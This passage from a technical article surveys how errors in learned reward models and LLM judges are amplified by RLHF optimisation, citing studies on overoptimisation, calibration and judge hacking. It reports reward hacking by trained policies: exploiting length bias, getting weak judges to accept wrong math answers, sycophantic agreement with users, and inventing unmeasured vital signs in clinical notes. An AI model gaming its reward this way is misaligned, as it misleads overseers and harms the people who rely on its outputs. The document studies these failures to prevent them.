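π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) points out that this policy can produce exactly the outputs that the reference policy can. Without the penalty, the optimum would typically be a single output, the one with the highest reward.

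If the fit overrates one output by e, the odds of producing that output rather than any correctly rated one grow by a factor of exp(e/τ). An error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.6 at τ = 1 and by 148 at τ = 0.1. A judge that gives a probability of 0.994 when the correct value is 0.99 overstates the reward gap by 0.5.

Such an error can reverse a preference. Suppose that A and B have true rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 and are equally likely under the reference policy. At τ = 0.1, optimising the true rewards makes A 7.4 times as likely as B. If the fitted reward for B is 0.5 too high and the one for A is correct, B becomes 20 times as likely as A.

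### How a rare output takes over

If all outputs are equally good, an overrated output with a reference probability of q makes up half of the optimised policy's outputs once its reward is too high by τ · log((1 − q)/q). For a one-in-a-million output, the required error is 13.8 at τ = 1 and 1.4 at τ = 0.1.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model of this problem. Good outputs have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge gives the bad ones a positive reward. Suppose this reward is 1 and one in 1,000 of the reference policy's outputs is bad. The judge's mean squared error on those 1,000 outputs is then only 0.004, but at τ = 0.1, 96% of the optimised policy's outputs are bad.

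They also prove a general limit on the damage, measured as the shortfall in true reward minus the KL penalty:

loss ≤ (1 / 2τ) × coverage factor × variance of the reward error.

The variance is taken over the outputs that people labelled. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under an optimised policy to its probability in the labelled sample. The policies considered range from the one optimised for the fitted reward to the one optimised for the true reward. In the example, the optimised policy produces bad outputs 957 times as often as the reference policy. A low average error therefore gives little protection if the labelled outputs come from the reference policy.

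A KL penalty does not always limit the damage either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. If this chance is 1/t², errors above 10,000 occur in one output in 100 million. Even if its outputs are no better than before, a policy that makes such errors occur in one output in 1,000 raises the average fitted reward by about 20, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01.

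If the errors are light-tailed, limiting the divergence also limits the gain in fitted reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has a light tail but no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues used the Starling 7B-alpha reward model to score 16,000 texts generated by a chat model, and found that the rewards were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. However, they doubt that the errors are independent of quality. For example, a bias towards length is not independent of quality if padding makes a reply worse.

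More preference data justifies more optimisation, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K can raise the average true reward by no more than

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the standard deviation of true rewards and p is the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to 15.6, which increases the largest possible gain by 8%. The proof treats the outputs' true rewards as independent, so a comparison reveals nothing about outputs outside it, whereas a real reward model generalises. Even so, a formula of this shape fitted their experiments closely (R² of 97% to 99%). In those experiments a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, and models with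 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from its preferences.

### Which errors are harmless?

An error that adds the same constant to every reward for a prompt has no effect, because Z cancels it. An error that multiplies every reward by c has the same effect as dividing τ by c. If a judge doubles every log-odds, an engineer can correct for this by doubling τ. An engineer who keeps the usual τ applies twice as much optimisation pressure as intended.

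The correction works only if the scale is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If a judge doubles the log-odds on coding questions but is accurate on casual chat, no single τ suits both, and the policy moves too far on code or not far enough on chat.

Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the rewards, so changing the gaps between rewards without changing their order doesn't affect which output is selected. It can also make an output at most n times as likely as before, however much the fitted reward is too high.

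A KL-penalised policy does respond to such changes. At τ = 1, three outputs that start out equally likely and have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 end up with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Raising the top reward from 2 to 4 keeps the ranking the same but changes the probabilities to 2%, 5% and 94%.

| Error in the fitted reward | Effect on a KL-penalised policy | Effect on best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Same constant added for every output to a prompt | None | None |
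| Every reward multiplied by c | Same as dividing τ by c | None |
| Gaps stretched unevenly, order preserved | Changes how far the policy moves towards each output | None |
| Different errors for different outputs | Can change which output is favoured | Can change which output is selected |

### Judge errors that reach the policy

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out which of a judge's errors damage the policy when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The judge's error on a pair is its probability of preferring the first output minus the share of people who prefer that output. Multiplying each error by the pair's difference in a feature, such as length, and averaging over all compared pairs gives the judge's push on that feature's weight. With a single feature, an average of zero leaves the weight correct, however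 large the individual errors, but with several features, the push on one can also affect the weights of the others.

Suppose people don't care about length, but the judge gives a reply one unit longer than its rival a 0.6 probability of being better in casual chat and 0.4 on coding questions. In an even mix, the errors cancel, and a reward model whose only input is length gives it no weight. If 80% of the pairs come from chat, the average label for the longer reply is 0.56 and the weight on length is 0.24 per unit. Optimising this reward at τ = 1 then multiplies the odds of a reply relative to one 20 units shorter by about 120.

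The choice of pairs can expose a bias that was hidden in the original mix. This is a risk in active learning, where an algorithm selects the comparisons that seem most informative. Calibrating the judge beforehand does not rule it out, because calibration only makes the errors average zero among pairs with the same stated probability in the sample used for the check. Among those pairs, the errors may still correlate with response length.

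A wrong weight also has to matter to the policy. For a small error h in one feature's weight, the loss is approximately

h² · Var(feature) / (2τ),

where the variance is over the outputs of the policy that is optimal for the true reward. If all of that policy's replies to a prompt have the same length, a small error in the weight on length costs nothing. If the variance is 1, the error of 0.24 costs about 0.03 at τ = 1 and ten times as much at τ = 0.1.

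Du and colleagues use these results to choose which pairs to send to a judge. Their method fits the human reward and the judge's deviations from it together. It favours pairs that reveal something about the human reward that the judge's bias could not explain, and it prioritises features that affect the policy. They tested it on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, up to 512 human labels and up to 1,024 judge labels, giving ties half credit.

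The table shows the average loss and how often each fit agreed with human choices on held-out pairs:

| How the pairs were chosen | Policy loss (thousandths) | Agreement with people |
|---|---:|---:|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random pairs | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Same method, ignoring judge bias when choosing | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| Full method | 1.99 | 58.3% |

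Accounting for the judge's bias when choosing pairs cut the loss by 29% but barely changed accuracy. Choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than collecting no new labels. The loss was calculated from a reward fitted to other human votes, with only two features for the reward and two for the judge's bias. Nobody trained a language model on the results. The method also needs earlier human and judge labels to estimate the bias, and in simulations with too few of them it did worse than the version that ignored bias.

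### Extrapolating along one feature

Suppose a reward model gives each reply a reward of w times the number of worked examples it contains, and the replies in the training pairs have between zero and two examples. If the judge's label for one extra example is 0.73, and its label for two follows Bradley–Terry, the fitted slope w is 1. If the label for one extra example is instead 0.99, the slope is 4.6. Hard labels that always favour the reply with more examples give no finite slope.

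A reply with 20 examples then scores 20 under the first fit and 92 under the second. Whether the optimised policy produces such a reply also depends on the reference policy. Suppose each extra example makes a reply ten times less likely under the reference policy. At τ = 1, a slope of 1 multiplies the odds by only 2.7 per example, which doesn't offset this, so the optimised policy still writes short replies. A slope of 4.6 multiplies the odds by 99, so each extra example makes a reply about ten times more likely, and the policy adds as many as it can fit.

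The treatment of ties changes the fitted slope, which is the reward added per example. If the judge follows the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3, the true slope is 1 and every pair differs by one example, then counting each tie as half a win gives a slope of 0.77 and discarding ties gives 1.47. A reply with 20 examples then scores about 15 or 29 instead of 20. Missing comparisons also change the slope. If the judge prefers the reply with more examples with probability 0.99, whether the difference is one or two, the fitted slope is 4.6 when all pairs differ by one and 3.5 when there are equal numbers of both kinds.

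An engineer can correct an overstated slope by raising τ. At τ = 4.6, the steeper fit gives the same policy as the gentler one does at τ = 1. But the true reward may rise up to three examples and then fall, because readers like the first three and find the rest tedious. Soft labels for replies with zero, one or two examples can set the right slope over that range, but no label from it can reveal the later fall, because the correct labels are the same with or without it. Beyond the training range, a neural network might level off instead of continuing in a straight line, but either would be a guess.

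### Adding the fitted reward to a task reward

Scale matters in a different way when an agent receives two rewards at once. Klissarov and colleagues trained their NetHack agents on a weighted sum of the judge-based reward and the game's own reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task, plus 0.2 times the fitted reward, and must choose between finishing the task and reaching a message the judge prefers.

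If the fitted gap between the two is 8, the message is worth an extra 1.6 and the agent abandons the task. If the gap is 2.2, as it is with a soft label of 0.9, the message is worth an extra 0.44 and the agent finishes the task. The agent's choice changes at a gap of 5, which corresponds to a label of 0.993. With a hard label, the outcome depends on when training stops. In the earlier calculation for a single pair, the gap passes 5 after about 150 units of training time.

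Changing τ can't repair this, because τ applies to the sum of the two rewards and doesn't change how they trade off against each other. The engineer has to change the weight or the scale of the fitted reward. The standardisation that Klissarov and colleagues used removes any uniform scaling error. But the standard deviation mostly reflects typical messages, so an extreme message's reward can still be many standard deviations above the mean.

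Repetition can also make the message worth more than the task, which takes three appearances at 0.44 each. If the reward were divided by the cube of the message's count, as in NetHack, even endless repetition within an episode would earn only 1.2 times as much as the first appearance.

### Bounded and saturating rewards

One remedy is to transform the reward so that it levels off at high values before optimising it. Preference data determine rewards only up to an added constant for each prompt, so a non-linear transform needs a fixed zero point. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, subtract the reward of a reference reply, r_ref, and take the logarithm of the logistic function, log σ(r − r_ref). For helpfulness, they set r_ref at the 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's replies.

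Suppose one reply beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. At τ = 1, optimising the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second reply against the first by ten, relative to the reference policy. Optimising the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01.

The transform also changes how rewards add up. Suppose one reply beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have the same sum, because the second reply's very high harmlessness score offsets its poor helpfulness score. After the transform, the first reply is favoured by a factor of 1.8.

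Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the logistic function itself, σ(r − r_ref), which is the fitted probability that a reply beats the reference. They also tested simpler methods, including a ceiling. The table shows how three transforms treat the same rewards:

| Reward relative to the reference | Ceiling of 5 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
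| −5 | −5 | −5.01 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 2.2 | −0.11 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 5 | −0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 |

All three discard most of the difference between a very good reply and an even better one, whether or not that difference is real. The sigmoid also flattens the bottom of the scale, so a policy gains little by turning a terrible reply into a bad one, whereas the log-sigmoid still rewards that improvement.

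A more drastic option, in *InfAlign* (2024), is to replace each reward with its quantile among the reference policy's replies to the same prompt. The quantile lies between 0 and 1, and errors that preserve the order of the rewards don't change it. But it discards the size of the gaps between rewards, so the best of a hundred nearly identical replies scores about as far above the median as a safe reply does among mostly dangerous ones.

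Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO on several versions of the same fitted reward. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---:|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Standardised | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest reward so far | 67.0% |
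| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Clipping failed completely, so a bound alone was evidently not enough. One possible reason is that the mean was a running average, so the clipping range could rise with the policy's rewards.

The sigmoid's success is also hard to explain by the KL-penalised optimum. A reward between 0 and 1 can multiply an output's relative odds by at most exp(1/τ), where τ is the penalty weight. This limit is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1, but the experiment used τ = 0.005, which raises it to e²⁰⁰. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, for quantile rewards, the optimal policies under different transforms converge as the penalty weight approaches zero. The sigmoid probably helped by slowing and steadying training, so that the policy had not reached a bad optimum when training stopped. Fu and colleagues report that the transform did little to improve the best checkpoint of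 each run and mainly kept later ones from getting worse.

The benefit was also smaller with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of replies to each prompt and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate ended near 62% with the sigmoid and 52% with the raw reward, but with Qwen3-4B the raw reward did slightly better, at 84% against 81%. PPO uses a separate network to predict future reward, which large rewards can destabilise. GRPO has no such network, and Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to this difference. The division may also contribute, because if every reply in a group scores between 0.999 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation makes those tiny differences large again.

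## Does calibration survive on the outputs that optimisation selects?

A reward model that is calibrated on held-out pairs may be badly calibrated on the outputs of the policy it trains. Few experiments have tested this. In those that have, a strong judge of mathematical answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but most of the weaker judges, which had also started out calibrated, ended up accepting more than half of the wrong answers.

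### Testing the largest gaps

To run the test, an engineer takes several hundred new prompts and, for each, draws one output from the optimised policy and one from the reference policy. The reward gap between the two outputs gives a predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. People then choose without knowing which policy wrote which output. The engineer sorts the pairs into bins by the size of the gap and, in each bin, compares the average predicted probability with how often people chose the higher-scoring output. The original judge should not supply these labels, because it would repeat its errors.

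The average mismatch is the expected calibration error used earlier for judges. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each prediction and the outcome, which is 0 or 1:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

If the outputs in each pair appear in random order, always predicting 0.5 gives a calibration error of about zero but a Brier score of 0.25. The Brier score therefore also penalises uninformative predictions.

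Both measures are averages, so a fault in a small bin barely affects them. Suppose that a reward model is well calibrated except on its largest gaps:

| Predicted probability | Observed share | Share of pairs before optimisation | Share of pairs after optimisation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.87 | 0.87 | 39% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 1% | 80% |

Before optimisation, the calibration error is 0.004 and the Brier score is 0.189, which is only 0.0015 higher than if the last bin were calibrated. After optimisation, the calibration error is 0.31 and the Brier score is 0.34, although the reward model is the same and only the mix of pairs has changed.

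Checking the top bin separately exposes such a fault with few labels, since 40 losses in 100 comparisons are hard to reconcile with a prediction of one loss. Confirming a large gap takes far more labels. If the higher-scoring output wins 300 comparisons in a row, the engineer can be 95% confident only that its true win rate is at least 99%, which corresponds to a gap of 4.6. Confirming a gap of 6.9 in the same way takes about 3,000 consecutive wins.

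In practice, a judge can also have similar average calibration errors on two benchmarks but different accuracy among the answers it rates highest. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* uses a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Before any correction, its calibration error was 0.096 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and 0.118 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Among answers that it rated above 0.9, 94% were right on MMLU-Pro but only 76% on GPQA. The GPQA figure is based on only 49 answers, but the judge did no better on code, where 74% of the 487 answers it rated above 0.9 were right.

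### A fitted reward that rises while quality falls

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used OpenAI's now-dated GPT-3 models. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and its score counted as true quality. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs, trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them, and optimised a policy against each reward model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the fitted reward kept climbing.

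Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R = d(α − β log d) for PPO,

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for PPO. The best-of-n formula, which Gao and colleagues chose using results for up to 1,000 samples, also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits the win rates of policies trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

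The gold model gave hard labels, always marking the higher-scoring output as the winner. Gao and colleagues therefore rescaled each fitted reward after the experiments to match soft labels from the gold model on held-back pairs, which is the same kind of correction as Platt scaling. Rescaling does not change which output best-of-n selects, so the gold score would have fallen just as much if they had rescaled first. A reward model can have the right scale on ordinary pairs and still be badly wrong about the outputs that optimisation selects.

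Gao and colleagues' explanation separates noise from extrapolation. Suppose the fitted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An output whose fitted reward is 4 above average then has an expected true reward only 2 above average. Halving each fitted reward's distance from the average corrects this at every level, and stronger optimisation still improves quality, so noise of this kind cannot make the gold score fall. They mainly blame outputs unlike the training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps, where a slope fitted to ordinary pairs can't correct the reward model's error.

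In the main test, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't change the gold score at any given divergence, though this result may depend on the training settings. The experiments also leave out label errors, because the gold model is correct by definition.

### Softening the labels during training

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) argue in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that hard labels do the most damage on rare comparisons. Suppose output A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have rewards of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C. C has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, the best fit puts C's reward infinitely far above A's, and optimisation selects C even though the reward model fits the other 1,000 comparisons well.

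Their remedy changes the labels along with the model. After each pass through the data, it replaces every label y with

y ← (1 − w)y + wσ(r₁ − r₂),

a weighted average of the old label and the model's own prediction. With w = 0.7, the value in their language-model experiments, a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.6 give a new label of 0.72. Frequent comparisons change the rewards before their labels have softened much. The label of a rare comparison softens first and then has little effect on the rewards.

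The update rule implies a limit on the gap that one comparison can create. Write λ for the speed at which the label moves, relative to the speed at which the gap moves. If the comparison starts with a label of 1 and a gap of 0 and affects nothing else, small steps keep y + λg equal to 1. The label and the prediction therefore meet where

1 − σ(g) = λg.

The final gap is 1.6 for λ = 0.1, 0.40 for λ = 1 and 0.05 for λ = 10. A penalty of (λ/2)g² with a hard label would give the same gaps, so in this simple case smoothing works as regularisation. Unlike a judge's probabilities, the smoothed labels come from the reward model itself and add no information about how strong each preference is.

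Zhu and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's conversation data, using labels sampled from a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judgements. They fitted reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to these labels. With ordinary training, the loss on test pairs began to rise after one or two passes through the data, whereas with smoothing it kept falling until training converged.

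Zhu and colleagues then trained a small policy with PPO against each method's best checkpoint. The true reward fell within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model and kept rising with the smoothed one. Late overfitting doesn't explain the difference, because the ordinary model also came from its best checkpoint. This is good evidence that softer labels can delay overoptimisation, but the researchers did not measure calibration on the policy's outputs.

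The method is also aimed at random errors, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may contribute to overoptimisation. If a judge favours longer replies in thousands of pairs, smoothing would probably leave that preference in place because it is so common in the data.

### Calibration on the policy's own answers

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* directly measures calibration during optimisation. Its judge is a model of about 27 billion parameters with an added output layer trained to choose between options. For each answer to a mathematics problem, the judge gives the probability that the final result is correct, averaged over both orders of the options. The researchers fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, then left it unchanged during training.

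The judge's probability served as the reward for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, over 100 steps of GRPO. The researchers checked all 25,600 training answers against an answer key that the judge never saw. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with a judge built on the same underlying model that used ordinary token probabilities:

| Measure | Judge with added layer | Token-probability judge |
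|---|---:|---:|
| Calibration error on the policy's answers | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score on the policy's answers | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Policy's accuracy on new problems | 76.8% | 75.5% |

Both judges undervalued the answers on average, and the gap between reward and accuracy stayed fairly steady throughout training. Each judge trained its own policy, so the calibration figures describe different sets of answers. The figures also average over all levels of confidence, so they could hide poor calibration in the top bin, as in the earlier example.

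The policy's accuracy started at 72.2% and reached 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward. One judge had about half the calibration error of the other, but the 1.3-point difference between their policies was within the noise (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1). A better judge could contribute little because errors shared by all the answers to a problem don't affect GRPO, and in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all were wrong.

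A separate run lasted only 50 steps and used 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. It still gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one 89% of the time. The difficulty of the problems probably explains the overconfidence better than optimisation does, because the share of wrong answers that the judge rated as correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout.

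These results concern correctness, where every problem has one right answer, and may not hold for preferences. They come from one run per reward with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and the researchers work for FuturixAI, which built the judge.

### When the judge is easier to fool

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports much worse results with smaller judges. Two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned to solve school mathematics problems. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and gave the probability that an answer was correct. Wang fitted a Platt correction for each judge on answers from before training, then trained the policies without a KL penalty.

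To track exploitation, Wang set a threshold for each judge that 80% of correct answers passed at the start, then measured how many wrong answers passed it later. The table gives the results for the smaller policy, which began with an accuracy of 33% on new problems:

| Judge | Chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one, at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
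|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.5% | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.4% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 82.9% | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2% | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.9% | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74.0% | 45% | 99% | 9% |

The accepted answers were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong final sum. Wang did not track calibration error, but probabilities that rise while accuracy stays flat or falls cannot stay calibrated.

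When the reward was correctness, the larger policy gained 5.4 points and the smaller one gained 2.2, which was within the noise. The smaller policy's own limitations may therefore partly explain why it failed to improve, but they wouldn't explain a fall from 33% to 2%.

Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, judges that ranked answers better at the start were fooled less (rank correlation −0.69). Within each family of models, the larger judge also did better, but size was a poor predictor across families. The data do not show whether the judge's own ability matters more than its advantage over the policy, and each pairing had only two to four runs. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction.

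Both this study and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used a Platt correction fitted before training, so starting out calibrated was evidently not enough. The length of training doesn't explain the different outcomes either, since Wang's judges typically began accepting many more wrong answers within 50 steps. The outcomes most likely differed because the larger judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It ranked them correctly 95.6% of the time on its policy's own answers, although the problems and policies also differed.

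### Choosing which outputs experts label

Labels collected on ordinary outputs to correct a judge before optimisation seldom cover the rare outputs that the optimised policy will favour. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling to find these. For each output, they calculate the highest probability it could receive from optimising any reward within a chosen distance of the judge's reward, then sample outputs in proportion to that probability. This minimises the worst-case coverage factor in their limit on the damage from reward errors. In practice, they optimise a trial policy against the uncorrected judge, sample outputs from that policy and keep the less likely ones more often.

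They tested the method on trivia questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. The language model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% afterwards. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. With 256 labels from envelope sampling, the error rate fell to 2.1%. The experiment allowed only two answers per question and calculated the optimised policy instead of training it.

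In a more realistic test, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the judge rewarded completeness. This encouraged the model to invent vital signs, such as a pulse that nobody had measured. The researchers chose eight notes for labelling, and another language model used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. They then trained the writer with DPO:

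| Labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling mainly prevented harm, since quality ended barely above its starting level. A language model also labelled the notes and scored their quality, which doctors would normally do. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which an engineer usually can't verify.

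A simpler alternative is to label outputs from the trial policy without favouring the less likely ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that favouring them was necessary when the judge overrated some bad outputs more than others. A calibration test still needs new outputs from the final policy, whichever sample is used to correct the judge.

### Isolating the treatment of labels

No experiment described here keeps the judge and the pairs fixed, varies only the treatment of probabilities, ties or cycles, and then measures calibration on the optimised outputs. The PaLM 2 comparison of soft and hard labels trained policies but had no separate reward model to test. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* measured calibration during optimisation but compared two judges, not two ways of fitting a reward to the same judge's labels.

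Aouad and colleagues came closest to testing this. They used their stand-in for people to label the same 300,000 pairs of replies in two ways. For one set of labels, they always picked the higher-scoring reply as the winner, and for the other, they sampled the winner from the Bradley–Terry probability. The two sets disagreed on 33.6% of the pairs. For each of two model sizes, they fitted reward models to both sets, starting from the same weights and using the pairs in the same order.

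They then optimised over 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, using either best-of-n or the KL-penalised optimum. With both kinds of label, the highest true reward reached grew with the number of comparisons roughly as their formula predicts, though the fit was somewhat looser with sampled labels. For the smaller model with best-of-n, R² was 95% with sampled labels and 99% with the others. The experiment shows that this pattern holds even with a lot of label noise, but it measured true reward instead of calibration and did not use the exact probabilities as labels.

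A direct test would fit a separate reward model for each treatment of the same judgements, optimise the same starting policy against each one, and collect human labels on the results. At the same penalty weight, a reward model with larger reward gaps moves the policy further, so the test should also compare the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. Otherwise, a treatment that merely shrinks every gap could appear better calibrated under optimisation only because its policy was optimised less.
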